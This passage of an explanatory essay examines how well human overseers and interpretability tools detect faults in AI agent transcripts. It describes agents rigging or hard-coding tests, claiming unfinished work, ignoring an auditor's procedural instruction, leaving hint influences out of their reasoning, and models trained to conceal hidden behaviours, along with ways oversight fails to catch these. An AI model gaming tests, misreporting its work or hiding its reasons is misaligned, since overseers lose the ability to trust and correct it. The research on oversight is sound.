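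About half of those 750 would have looked fine to a reader who checked only the arithmetic and the layout. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's example, a salt marsh contains 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution could add the number of manatees where it should have added the number of glands, and the total would still be correct. To catch this, a reader has to go back to the problem and check which 21 belongs in that step.

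In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in the opening part of every solution that a model learned from. The model trained on lightly scrambled solutions answered about as accurately as the normal one, though none of its written reasoning was valid. Text can therefore help a model reach an answer even when it doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the most capable models, which are thousands of times larger. They also measured only whether the reasoning was valid, and valid reasoning can still leave out the real cause of an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested for such omissions by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and collecting the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Some hints played on a model's tendency to agree with its user. If the reasoning text never mentioned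 the hint, it had left out something that drove the answer.

The 12 models Young tested acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points.

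These findings undermine the idea that a careful reader can always see why a model did something, but transcripts can still contain useful cues. A sign that appears in 90% of cases, or even 40%, is worth knowing about, and plenty of sound medical judgement relies on weaker ones. Young also counted words that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader of the reasoning text sees much that the answer leaves out. The more serious problem is that a reader cannot assume the same odds hold for a different model, or for hard problems as well as easy ones. Reasoning text that does not mention a hint is fair evidence that the hint had no influence on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but poor evidence of this for Seed-1.6-Flash.

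#### Do readers find out when they are wrong?

In ordinary work, people who check transcripts mostly don't find out whether their judgements were right, since a missed fault may never surface. Feedback is even harder to get on judgements about why a model did something, because Levy and colleagues could establish the right answers only by running the model again with a sentence removed. An overseer who explains a thousand transcripts and is never corrected may produce quicker and more fluent explanations that are no more accurate.

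But feedback is easier to arrange than regular cues. Researchers can plant a fault, or train a model to behave badly in a known way, and then tell readers what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the next three. Everyone got the feedback, so practice alone may account for some of the rise.

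If people all plant faults in similar ways, readers may learn to recognise the signs of planting. They would then score well on tests that use planted faults without getting better at finding natural ones, as happens in a wicked environment. Nobody appears to have checked whether practising on models with planted behaviour helps readers spot behaviour that nobody planted.

#### Does an overseer need intuition at all?

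Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgements made without deliberate reasoning. But an overseer who suspects that the agent never compared the old and new sales figures can search the record for a comparison. That search gives the right answer whether or not the suspicion came from real skill. The argument against experienced readers therefore does not apply to much of what overseers do.

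Many faults also lie in what the agent did, which a reader can judge from a record of its actions without knowing the internal cause. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI to open each file separately. The AI agrees, then processes all 50 files in one batch. In the study, nine people who read only what the models had written identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed such an instruction about procedure. The log of the models' actions showed which sessions those were.

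Shin goes further and argues that no reader could ever reliably detect the difference from the text alone. Nine raters are far too few to support that claim, and the models were not recent. The more modest lesson is that a reader should compare an agent's account of its work with the log. This takes diligence and some knowledge of how to read a log, but no insight into the model's reasons.

For some anomalies, such as the remark about a "second reviewer" in step 9, it still matters why the model wrote something. If the record contains the source of the phrase, a search will find it. Otherwise, the overseer has to judge why the model wrote it, and this is the kind of judgement with the weakest evidence for skill.

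#### Good at one judgement and poor at the next

Some signs of trouble do recur. Agents rig tests in a few standard ways, and they often claim to have finished work that they haven't. A reader who has seen many examples and checked them against the log has had both regular cues and feedback. The argument therefore holds for some of the judgements involved in reading transcripts, but not for transcript reading in general. Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven skill normal and call it fractionated expertise. They mention auditors, who are skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but may do much less well with signs of fraud.

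Checking the sales-report transcript requires at least four different judgements. The last column of the table is a prediction based on the evidence above, because no experiment has compared them.

| Judgement | Are there regular cues? | Can the reader find out the answer? | Experience most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new query leave out shops with no sales? | yes, databases follow fixed rules | yes, by running the query | domain knowledge |
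| Did the agent compare the old and new figures? | yes, in the log of actions | yes, by searching the log | a little of any kind |
| Is the remark about a second reviewer harmless? | some, but they differ between models | only if the source is in the record | transcript reading, with the same model |
| Why did the agent rewrite the failing test? | weak ones | only by running the model again with something changed | none that anyone has demonstrated |

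Kahneman and Klein also regard recognising that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. This favours experienced readers, because an overseer who senses that something is off can investigate even without knowing what it is. But people learn to recognise the abnormal by learning what is normal, and what is normal in AI transcripts keeps changing.

### When a new model makes old skill unreliable

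One of the five frequent chatbot users whom Russell and colleagues tested became much worse at spotting AI-written articles when they came from a newer model. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three sets, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next set came from o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and the reader caught 16.7%. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the reader caught none.

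The reader had come to treat contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. This cue had been reliable but was now misleading, and the reader could not tell this from the articles. The other four readers still caught at least 90% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles, relying on different signs, such as the flow of an article or the sound of its quotations. Readers' average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.39 on the first set to 4.21 on o1-Pro's.

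Even a modest change of model can affect a reader's accuracy. Another of the five readers, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on vocabulary that ChatGPT overuses. On the set that included Claude's articles, this reader wrongly accused 30% of the human authors of using AI, after accusing none in the first set.

Overseers face the same risk with reasoning text. Someone who had worked for a year with a model whose reasoning text nearly always shows what influenced the model would learn, correctly, that text with no sign of outside influence is reassuring. If the company then switched to a model whose text shows these influences only 40% of the time, that lesson would be wrong, though the transcripts might look much the same. The results of Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder tasks could cause a similar problem without a change of model, because a reader who learned to trust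 the reasoning on routine tasks would have no warning that it had become less reliable.

Domain knowledge should stay useful longer than familiarity with particular models. A query that mistakenly leaves out shops with no sales has the same fault whichever model wrote it, so a programmer who learned to check for this ten years ago can still find it today. The same programmer may also have a habit of skipping remarks about file names, which may be safe only with the models they were reading when they formed it.

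## Reading displays of a model's internals

Interpretability displays might show an overseer influences that the model left out of its written reasoning. Two kinds are widely used: lists of the features active at a particular word, and attribution graphs, which show how features influenced other features. It is easy to read too much into either kind, because a display full of sensible labels can still reveal little about the model.

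### How researchers make a feature list

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers holds a row of numbers, 2,304 of them in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. People can't interpret these numbers one at a time, because a single number can respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across the row.

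A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as rebuilding the row of numbers, x, from a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active at this word. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features. Researchers train the autoencoder to make the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the z's at zero, so at most a few hundred features are active at once.

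This training produces features without labels. Another language model usually writes the labels afterwards, by reading the passages that activated a feature most strongly and briefly describing what they share. People can check few of these labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number of features at 16,384 to 262,144 and notes that researchers often inspect only about a hundred by hand. They also have no answer key, because nobody knows independently what a feature stands for.

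The following invented list could come from step 8 of the sales-report transcript, where the agent rewrites the failing test.

| Label of the feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| software tests | 14.2 |
| calendar dates | 11.0 |
| values typed in by hand | 6.3 |
| making excuses | 2.1 |

An overseer looking for an expected fault would scan the list for labels about cheating or deception. One looking for something unexpected would scan it for a concept that doesn't belong in the run. "Making excuses" comes closest, while the other three labels mostly repeat what is on the page. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how looking for out-of-place concepts worked on models trained to keep a word secret. The word's concept was active just as the model began its answer, although the word appeared nowhere in the conversation.

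A missing feature is harder to interpret. If no feature about comparing figures is active during the run, the agent may never have considered a comparison, or the autoencoder may have no feature for it. Korznikov and colleagues measured how much autoencoders miss by generating artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so they looked successful by the usual measure. They recovered almost exclusively the most common features, but overseers are usually looking for something rare. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may differ in a real model.

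The labels can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues describe features that respond to passages with no common theme, and labels that miss a shared spelling pattern or context. Sometimes two features split one concept with no clear boundary, so a reader who relies on one will overlook many cases. Dominant features are no more trustworthy than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most dominant quarter of features scored slightly lower than the rest on a test of whether each represented a single concept (61.8% against 64.1%).

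### How researchers make an attribution graph

In an attribution graph, each dot is an active feature, and each line is an estimate of how much an earlier feature raised or lowered a later one. A feature list doesn't include these estimates, so it can't show whether one concept led to another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) explains how researchers calculate the lines. Each line's weight is the rate at which the later feature's score changes as the earlier feature gets stronger. If the earlier feature has a strength of 4 and the weight is 0.5, removing that feature should lower the later one's score by 2.

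An overseer could use such a graph to trace a decision backwards. In the sales-report run, a strong line from "failed test" to the rewriting of the test would be unsurprising. A line from the second reviewer at step 9 to the renaming of the files would suggest that the odd remark had affected what the agent did. If another line led back to the contents of a file, the overseer would know to check that file for slipped-in instructions.

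These estimates are most reliable for small changes, but even a small change can make them wrong. One common type of autoencoder keeps only the features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps three, and the top four scores are 5.0, 4.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If removing an earlier feature lowers the third score by 0.2, the third feature falls below the fourth and is set to zero. The fourth, which wasn't on the graph, appears with a strength of 3.0. Someone reading the graph would have expected the third feature to drop by only 0.2.

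In five pairs of published autoencoders, Li found that removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. For one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. A corrected graph that reselected the active features reduced the error to 0.121. But in a test of grammar, the corrected graph was worse than the original at predicting how the model's own output would change. Correcting a graph can therefore make it describe the autoencoder more accurately but the model less accurately. Li's models were tiny by current standards, so the figures may differ for the systems that overseers check.

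### Sensible labels from random networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps can mislead. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. When the researchers replaced the network's learned settings with random ones, some methods for making the maps still produced much the same results, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

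Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, made copies with randomized parameters, and trained autoencoders on both. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge which words in other passages had activated each feature. In many cases, the labels worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially when the models were large. In a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

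The control helps explain the result. A random network hasn't learned anything, but it still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "date", and a language model can label it correctly. The label describes the text accurately but doesn't show what the model has learned to do with it. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features from random models tended to respond to only one word or a few.

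Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the real model and making part of the autoencoder random.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the model's activity that it reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting from a label which passages activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept, such as a news topic, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
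| Success at changing one fact, such as Paris's country, without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Among the partly random autoencoders, the closest matches came mostly from a version whose patterns could shift during training, as long as they stayed within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because two random patterns of this length are nearly at right angles. With completely fixed patterns, one autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation. When the researchers fixed at random what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the label test. So training does achieve something, but a sensible label is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders but do not reject the method itself.

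An overseer may mistake a display that only repeats the text for evidence of what the model is computing. A feature labelled "code review" would probably be active at step 9 of the sales-report transcript just because the line contains the word "reviewer". The feature might well appear even if the model had never been trained.

### How well people read displays

Two older studies found that people can do badly even with displays of much simpler models. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using two popular tools that chart how a model's inputs affect its predictions, observing 11 and surveying 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Their professional experience building models did not prevent these mistakes.

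In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Their series of experiments had 3,800 participants in total. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Inaccuracy can't have been the cause, because the display was complete and accurate. A feature list for a language model is incomplete, not reliably accurate, and much longer.

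The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from a study of image-recognition networks. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly activated a feature and asked which of two new images would also do so. People were right 82% of the time with artificial images designed to activate the feature, and 92% with ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, those who already knew about such networks did no better than the rest (p = .44). The researchers made the task as easy as possible and told participants the right answer after every attempt, which left little room for prior expertise to help. Also, 23 people might not have been enough to detect a modest advantage.

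A harder version of the task gave less encouraging results. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked crowd workers and experts to predict how covering part of an image would change a feature's activity. Participants were right 68% of the time with pictures of what activated the feature, compared with 60% without. The pictures helped only a little, even though predicting the effect of a change is closer to what an overseer wants to do.

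Recent tests with language models are small, and mostly ask the easier question.

- In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether features would be active on particular passages. Their combined judgement was right for 27 of 30, but the researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores.
- For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people had to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with the best labelling method and 31.7 with another, so their success depended heavily on who or what had written the labels.
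- In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English made the same predictions as an AI scorer 97.3% of the time.

The last result suggests that matching labels to passages takes little more than ordinary reading ability. It also makes the random-network tests more relevant to people, because human readers would probably have found the features about as readable as the AI scorers in those tests did.

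None of these experiments compares experts with novices at finding faults in a language model's feature lists or attribution graphs, and no other published experiment seems to. Almost all the evidence on whether the displays help anyone find faults comes from AI investigators.

### AI investigators with the same tools

Two studies in 2026 gave interpretability tools to AI agents and measured whether the agents investigated better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. One behaviour was hard-coding test cases, much as the agent did at step 8. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

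With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not involve looking inside the model. It used another AI to write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Feature lists gave little benefit with any group of models. They did help with one model that had a bias against AI regulation. The investigator identified the bias in one of 16 attempts without the lists and eight of 16 with them, but three other tools led to 14 or 15 successes on the same model.

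Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead to the right answer. For the model that hard-coded tests, the list included a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had transcripts from an earlier automated audit, it spent time on hypotheses they suggested and missed behaviours it usually found without them.

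AuditBench might overstate how well tools that look inside a model work, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave unusually visible traces. In August, Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

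The researchers collected many such experiments and asked AI investigators to predict the results. An investigator saw the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Its score was the chance that it would rate an edit that had this effect above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.812 with feature lists. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with the lists. Two tools that describe a model's activity in sentences didn't help either.

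The tools did change the investigators' answers. With one of those sentence-writing tools, Opus recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and correctly dismissed 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.21, down from 1.26, and a criterion (c) of 0.27, up from 0.02. The tool made Opus less likely to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did.

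One reason is that the tools reveal concepts but rarely connections. The sentence-writing tool usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A suggestive concept could also mislead the investigator about the real cause. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer named "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions. The display was full of references to famous streamers, so the investigator concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. The investigator had given the right answer without the display.

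#### What this leaves unknown about people

These experiments can't show the effect of practice, because the investigators didn't build up experience from one case to the next. With feedback, people who read many feature lists might learn which labels to ignore.

People might also do better than the agents at turning a clue into a hypothesis. A programmer who had often seen agents rig tests could notice the feature about competitive programming and think of hard-coded answers. But the AuditBench investigator received lists of up to 50 features per word for 50 prompts, even if filtering removed many of them. A person would have to skim, and a striking label such as "deception" could shape what they looked for in everything they read afterwards.

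Some people have succeeded with such tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools or which kind of expertise led to their success.

### What could play the part of a biopsy

A radiologist who suspects cancer can find out from a biopsy whether the suspicion was right. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, readers of feature displays would need similar feedback before anyone should trust their intuition. Researchers have several candidates for this feedback, but each confirms something different.

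| Possible check | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try the label on new passages | the label describes what activates the feature | features from random networks can pass too |
| Change the feature inside the model and watch the output | the change affects the output | partly random autoencoders did as well at this |
| Train a model to have a known hidden behaviour | whether the reader found that behaviour | the behaviour may be easier to see than a natural one |
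| Edit the prompt and run the model again | whether that part of the prompt drove the behaviour | works only for causes that an edit can isolate |

Editing the prompt is the closest equivalent to a biopsy, because the result doesn't depend on the display or on anyone's interpretation of it. It is also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation of one behaviour takes 10 to 15 of these experiments and costs one or two dollars in fees for the AI investigator.

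But when overseers can easily edit the record and rerun the task, they have less reason to read the display at all. An overseer who wonders whether the second reviewer's remark influenced the agent can delete the remark's source, if the record contains one, and run the task again. Doctors, by contrast, look at scans first partly because they can't take tissue from every patient. Displays would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example when an overseer suspects that a model behaved well only because it had silently recognised a test. In those cases, however, readers also can't find out whether their interpretation was right. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tests with known answers are still a useful stand-in, since a tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on harder questions. The same reasoning applies to readers, although passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

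Radiologists also learn from healthy scans, and people who read displays of a model's internals need similar examples to learn when they are seeing meaning that isn't there. Feature lists from random networks could be those examples. An experimenter could mix them with lists from trained models and ask interpretability researchers, programmers and novices to tell them apart. The researchers should have an advantage if they know to look for abstract concepts and to distrust features that respond to a single word. If they found the random lists just as meaningful as the novices did, their experience would have taught them to explain displays but not to recognize when a display is meaningless.

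## Training and teams: practice with feedback, planted cases and mixed readers

Feature lists from random networks would be practice cases with known answers, like those radiology students and airport screeners already train on. Airports also plant fake threats among real luggage, journals run courses for reviewers, and hospitals have two people read the same scan. Almost all the evidence on these remedies comes from these fields. The closest to a trial with AI overseers is the programming study in which people fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but it had no control group.

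### Practising on cases with known answers

Perceptual training teaches people to recognise something by showing them many examples and giving the answer each time, with few explicit rules. It is meant for faults that readers look at but don't recognise. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 people, mostly students, who had never learned to read X-rays. The trainees judged whether each X-ray showed a broken hip, and after a mistake they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture.

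Chen and colleagues estimate that the five best novices in a group would match certified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes. They picked these five using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. But after 1,280 images, the average novice still had not caught up with even junior radiologists. The novices had also learned to answer only one question about one part of the body.

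People who practised only on 62 difficult images, four times each, did worse than people who saw 200 images of mixed difficulty. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the hard images misled people about what hips usually look like. Showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 different ones, so repeating images can help when labelled cases are scarce.

Lung tumours are harder to learn. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices for four days. The novices began at chance and improved, even on new images, but were still far from perfect at the end. They showed little benefit from the training when they saw only the tumour, cut out of a new image, but did much better when the cutout included some of the surrounding lung.

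Practice also seems to improve recognition more than searching. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had 16 people look for knives in X-rays of luggage and told them after every bag whether they were right. The share of knives they found rose from 71% in the first session to 80% in the fourth. They were no more likely to look at the knife than before, but more likely to recognise it when they did. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tried to improve the search directly by marking the areas people had already looked at, so that they could see what remained, but this did not help.

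In the fifth session McCarley and colleagues switched to knives of a different shape, and the hit rate fell to 76%. So about half the gain carried over to the new knives, which were much more like the practiced ones than a new kind of threat would be.

#### Learning what is harmless

Another approach is to teach people what safe things look like, so that anything else stands out. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) divided 60 people into three groups. One group practised naming dangerous objects, another practised naming safe ones, and the third did half of each. All three groups then judged six-item bags, half of which contained a dangerous object that nobody had seen in training.

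| Practised on | Dangerous bags flagged | Safe bags flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe objects | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Half of each | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

The people who had studied safe objects caught fewer of the dangerous bags, but they were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones because they raised far fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) of 1.46 implies that they would have caught about 88% of the dangerous bags if they had flagged safe bags as readily as the first group did. Mixed practice gave nearly the same sensitivity without making people as reluctant to flag a bag.

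This is the most promising result for faults that nobody has thought to include in a training set. But learning what is harmless is also how fingerprint analysts came to overlook a gorilla made of thick ridges. A reader who studies hundreds of sound AI runs might learn to ignore all remarks about file names. Learning something more specific, such as who normally gives an agent instructions, would be safer because a "second reviewer" would then stand out as unfamiliar.

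### A practice set made from AI runs

A company building a practice set for overseers would need runs whose faults it already knew. It could start from a sound version of the sales-report run, in which the agent repairs the date heading and compares the old and new figures for every shop. Other versions would include a rigged test, include an instruction that nobody in the record gave, or omit the comparison. The reader would mark the faulty passage or name the missing step, then see the answer and the part of the log that proves it. In radiology, a Norwegian-led team has built a web application that creates practice cases by adding simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays (AuntMinnieEurope, *New study shows how AI boosts radiologist perception training*).

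Time is the main obstacle. The novices who learned to see hip fractures spent about three seconds on each image. At ten minutes each, 1,121 transcripts would take 187 hours. Short excerpts would be quicker, and steps 7 and 8 are enough to show that the agent rigged a test. But trainees who see only excerpts can't learn to notice the missing comparison or the second reviewer, because noticing either requires the rest of the record.

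Readers might also learn to spot signs that a fault was planted, such as a typed-in line that doesn't match the model's style. Having a model produce the faulty run itself would be better, as would using real runs that someone has checked against the log, like the work reports Yang and colleagues labelled. The final test should include natural faults and at least one kind of fault that wasn't in the practice set.

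### Planting faults in real work

Practice before the job does little to reduce the reluctance to flag that develops when real faults are rare. Some airport screeners may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded X-ray of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener soon learns whether they caught it. Many airports follow European Union rules under which a screener who misses too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that American screeners face similar assessments.

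At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may not catch 88% of real ones. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images and judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

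Laboratory experiments give a better idea of whether planting works. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slower responses and pairs of searchers among those that failed. Short bursts of frequent targets worked best. As Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which held a threat. Ten blocks of 40 bags, half of which held a threat, interrupted the search, and people got feedback only during these blocks. They missed no more threats when threats were rare than when they were common, but they raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity hardly changed.

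Two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners' improvement carried over to the next set of bags, in which threats were rare again. The improvement probably doesn't last long. Chen and Howe estimate that the effect lasts a few dozen cases, so planting has to continue throughout the work.

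The effect is also narrow. Frequently planting one kind of tool helped people find another, rarer tool. But when a water bottle was the target in 44% of bags, people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1% of them. An overseer who regularly sees planted rigged tests will therefore probably stay alert to rigged tests, and perhaps to other ways of faking success, but there is little reason to expect them to notice text from an outsider.

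When faults are rare, feedback on every case makes overseers increasingly reluctant to flag cases. Telling them the answer only for planted transcripts would avoid this. Exaggerating their mistakes would cause the opposite problem. In one mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that overstated misses made people flag far too much.

Planted cases also add reading time. If ten of 10,000 transcripts are faulty, raising the share of faulty ones to 5% takes 516 planted transcripts, and raising it to 44% takes about 7,800. The added reading is smaller for someone who reads only transcripts that automated monitors have already flagged. For a team that reads 50 a week, five planted ones would be a modest burden.

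AI companies have the means to plant faults to keep human readers alert. Anthropic and Apollo Research have both planted faults to measure how well they are detected, but neither appears to have published a trial of planting them for this purpose.

### Warnings and short courses

Telling people about a blind spot takes less work than planting cases, but it has a poor record. People who knew about the original gorilla video were no better at noticing the other surprises in Simons's later one. Radiologists have talked about satisfaction of search for decades, yet those Hollingworth and colleagues tested still showed it. The radiology finding is weak evidence, since nobody compared radiologists who knew of the effect with others who didn't.

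The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were warned about the limits of the automatic checks, but they still missed most of the silent defects. There was no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped somewhat. The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest why it might not help more. One person knew when they were accepting work unchecked and called it "more of a discipline problem". Others realised only afterwards, when something had gone wrong. A warning gives the first person no new information, and the others may not notice when it applies.

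A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University suggested that guards could instead learn to notice rare threats through repetition, as adults learn vocabulary (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes*, 2013). This would turn an unexpected event into an expected one, so, as with planted cases, somebody has to think of the event first.

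Courses for scientific reviewers are a closer parallel to transcript reading, because the material is long and the faults lie in its meaning. In a trial that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* assessed three papers in which the researchers had planted nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers had face-to-face training, a self-taught package or neither. There were 607 of them, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. The training cannot have added much, because the averages were so low and so close together.

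Other courses have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews. The trials tested workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors. Their results varied a good deal, so a modest benefit is still possible. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that where short courses did help, the improvement soon faded.

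Lack of practice may be the reason. The hip-fracture novices judged hundreds of X-rays and were told the correct answer each time, whereas a *BMJ* reviewer takes nearly two hours over a single paper, so a short course has room for very few. *Problems with Peer Review* suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would serve as a practice set. Even so, a one-day course on reading AI transcripts would probably achieve about as much as the *BMJ*'s did.

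### What a second reader adds

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists view each mammogram, and a third settles any disagreement. The second reader is there to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each reader misses 40% of faults, and one reader's miss tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same fault. The share that both miss is then

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Two people with the same training are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose it covered half of all faults, and each reader misses 10% of the faults it covered and 70% of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but the share that both miss is now

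½(0.1 × 0.1) + ½(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.25

If the second reader's training had covered the other half instead, the sum would be

½(0.1 × 0.7) + ½(0.7 × 0.1) = 0.07

These readers are all equally good on their own, but one pair misses a quarter of the faults and another misses 7%. Real pairs seem closer to the first pair. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too.

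False alarms make a second similar reader look even less useful. If each reader independently flags 5% of sound transcripts, and a flag from either one counts, the pair will flag 9.75%. A single reader who flagged more readily, up to the same false-alarm rate, would catch 73% of the faults, assuming the d′ of 1.90 that follows from a 60% hit rate and 5% false alarms. The pair who trained together would catch 75%, and the pair with different training would catch 93%. Readers who trained together would probably share some false alarms, which would narrow their disadvantage a little.

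Chen and Howe tested a similar trade-off. In one condition, pairs of young adults with no radiology training searched images for a target that appeared 4% of the time. In the other, each image had only one initial reader, and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the overall share to 44%. In both conditions, additional people reviewed some of the decisions. In the experiment whose targets looked more like tumours, planting targets raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same as with two readers. In the experiment with letters, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target when targets were planted, compared with 14 seconds in the paired condition.

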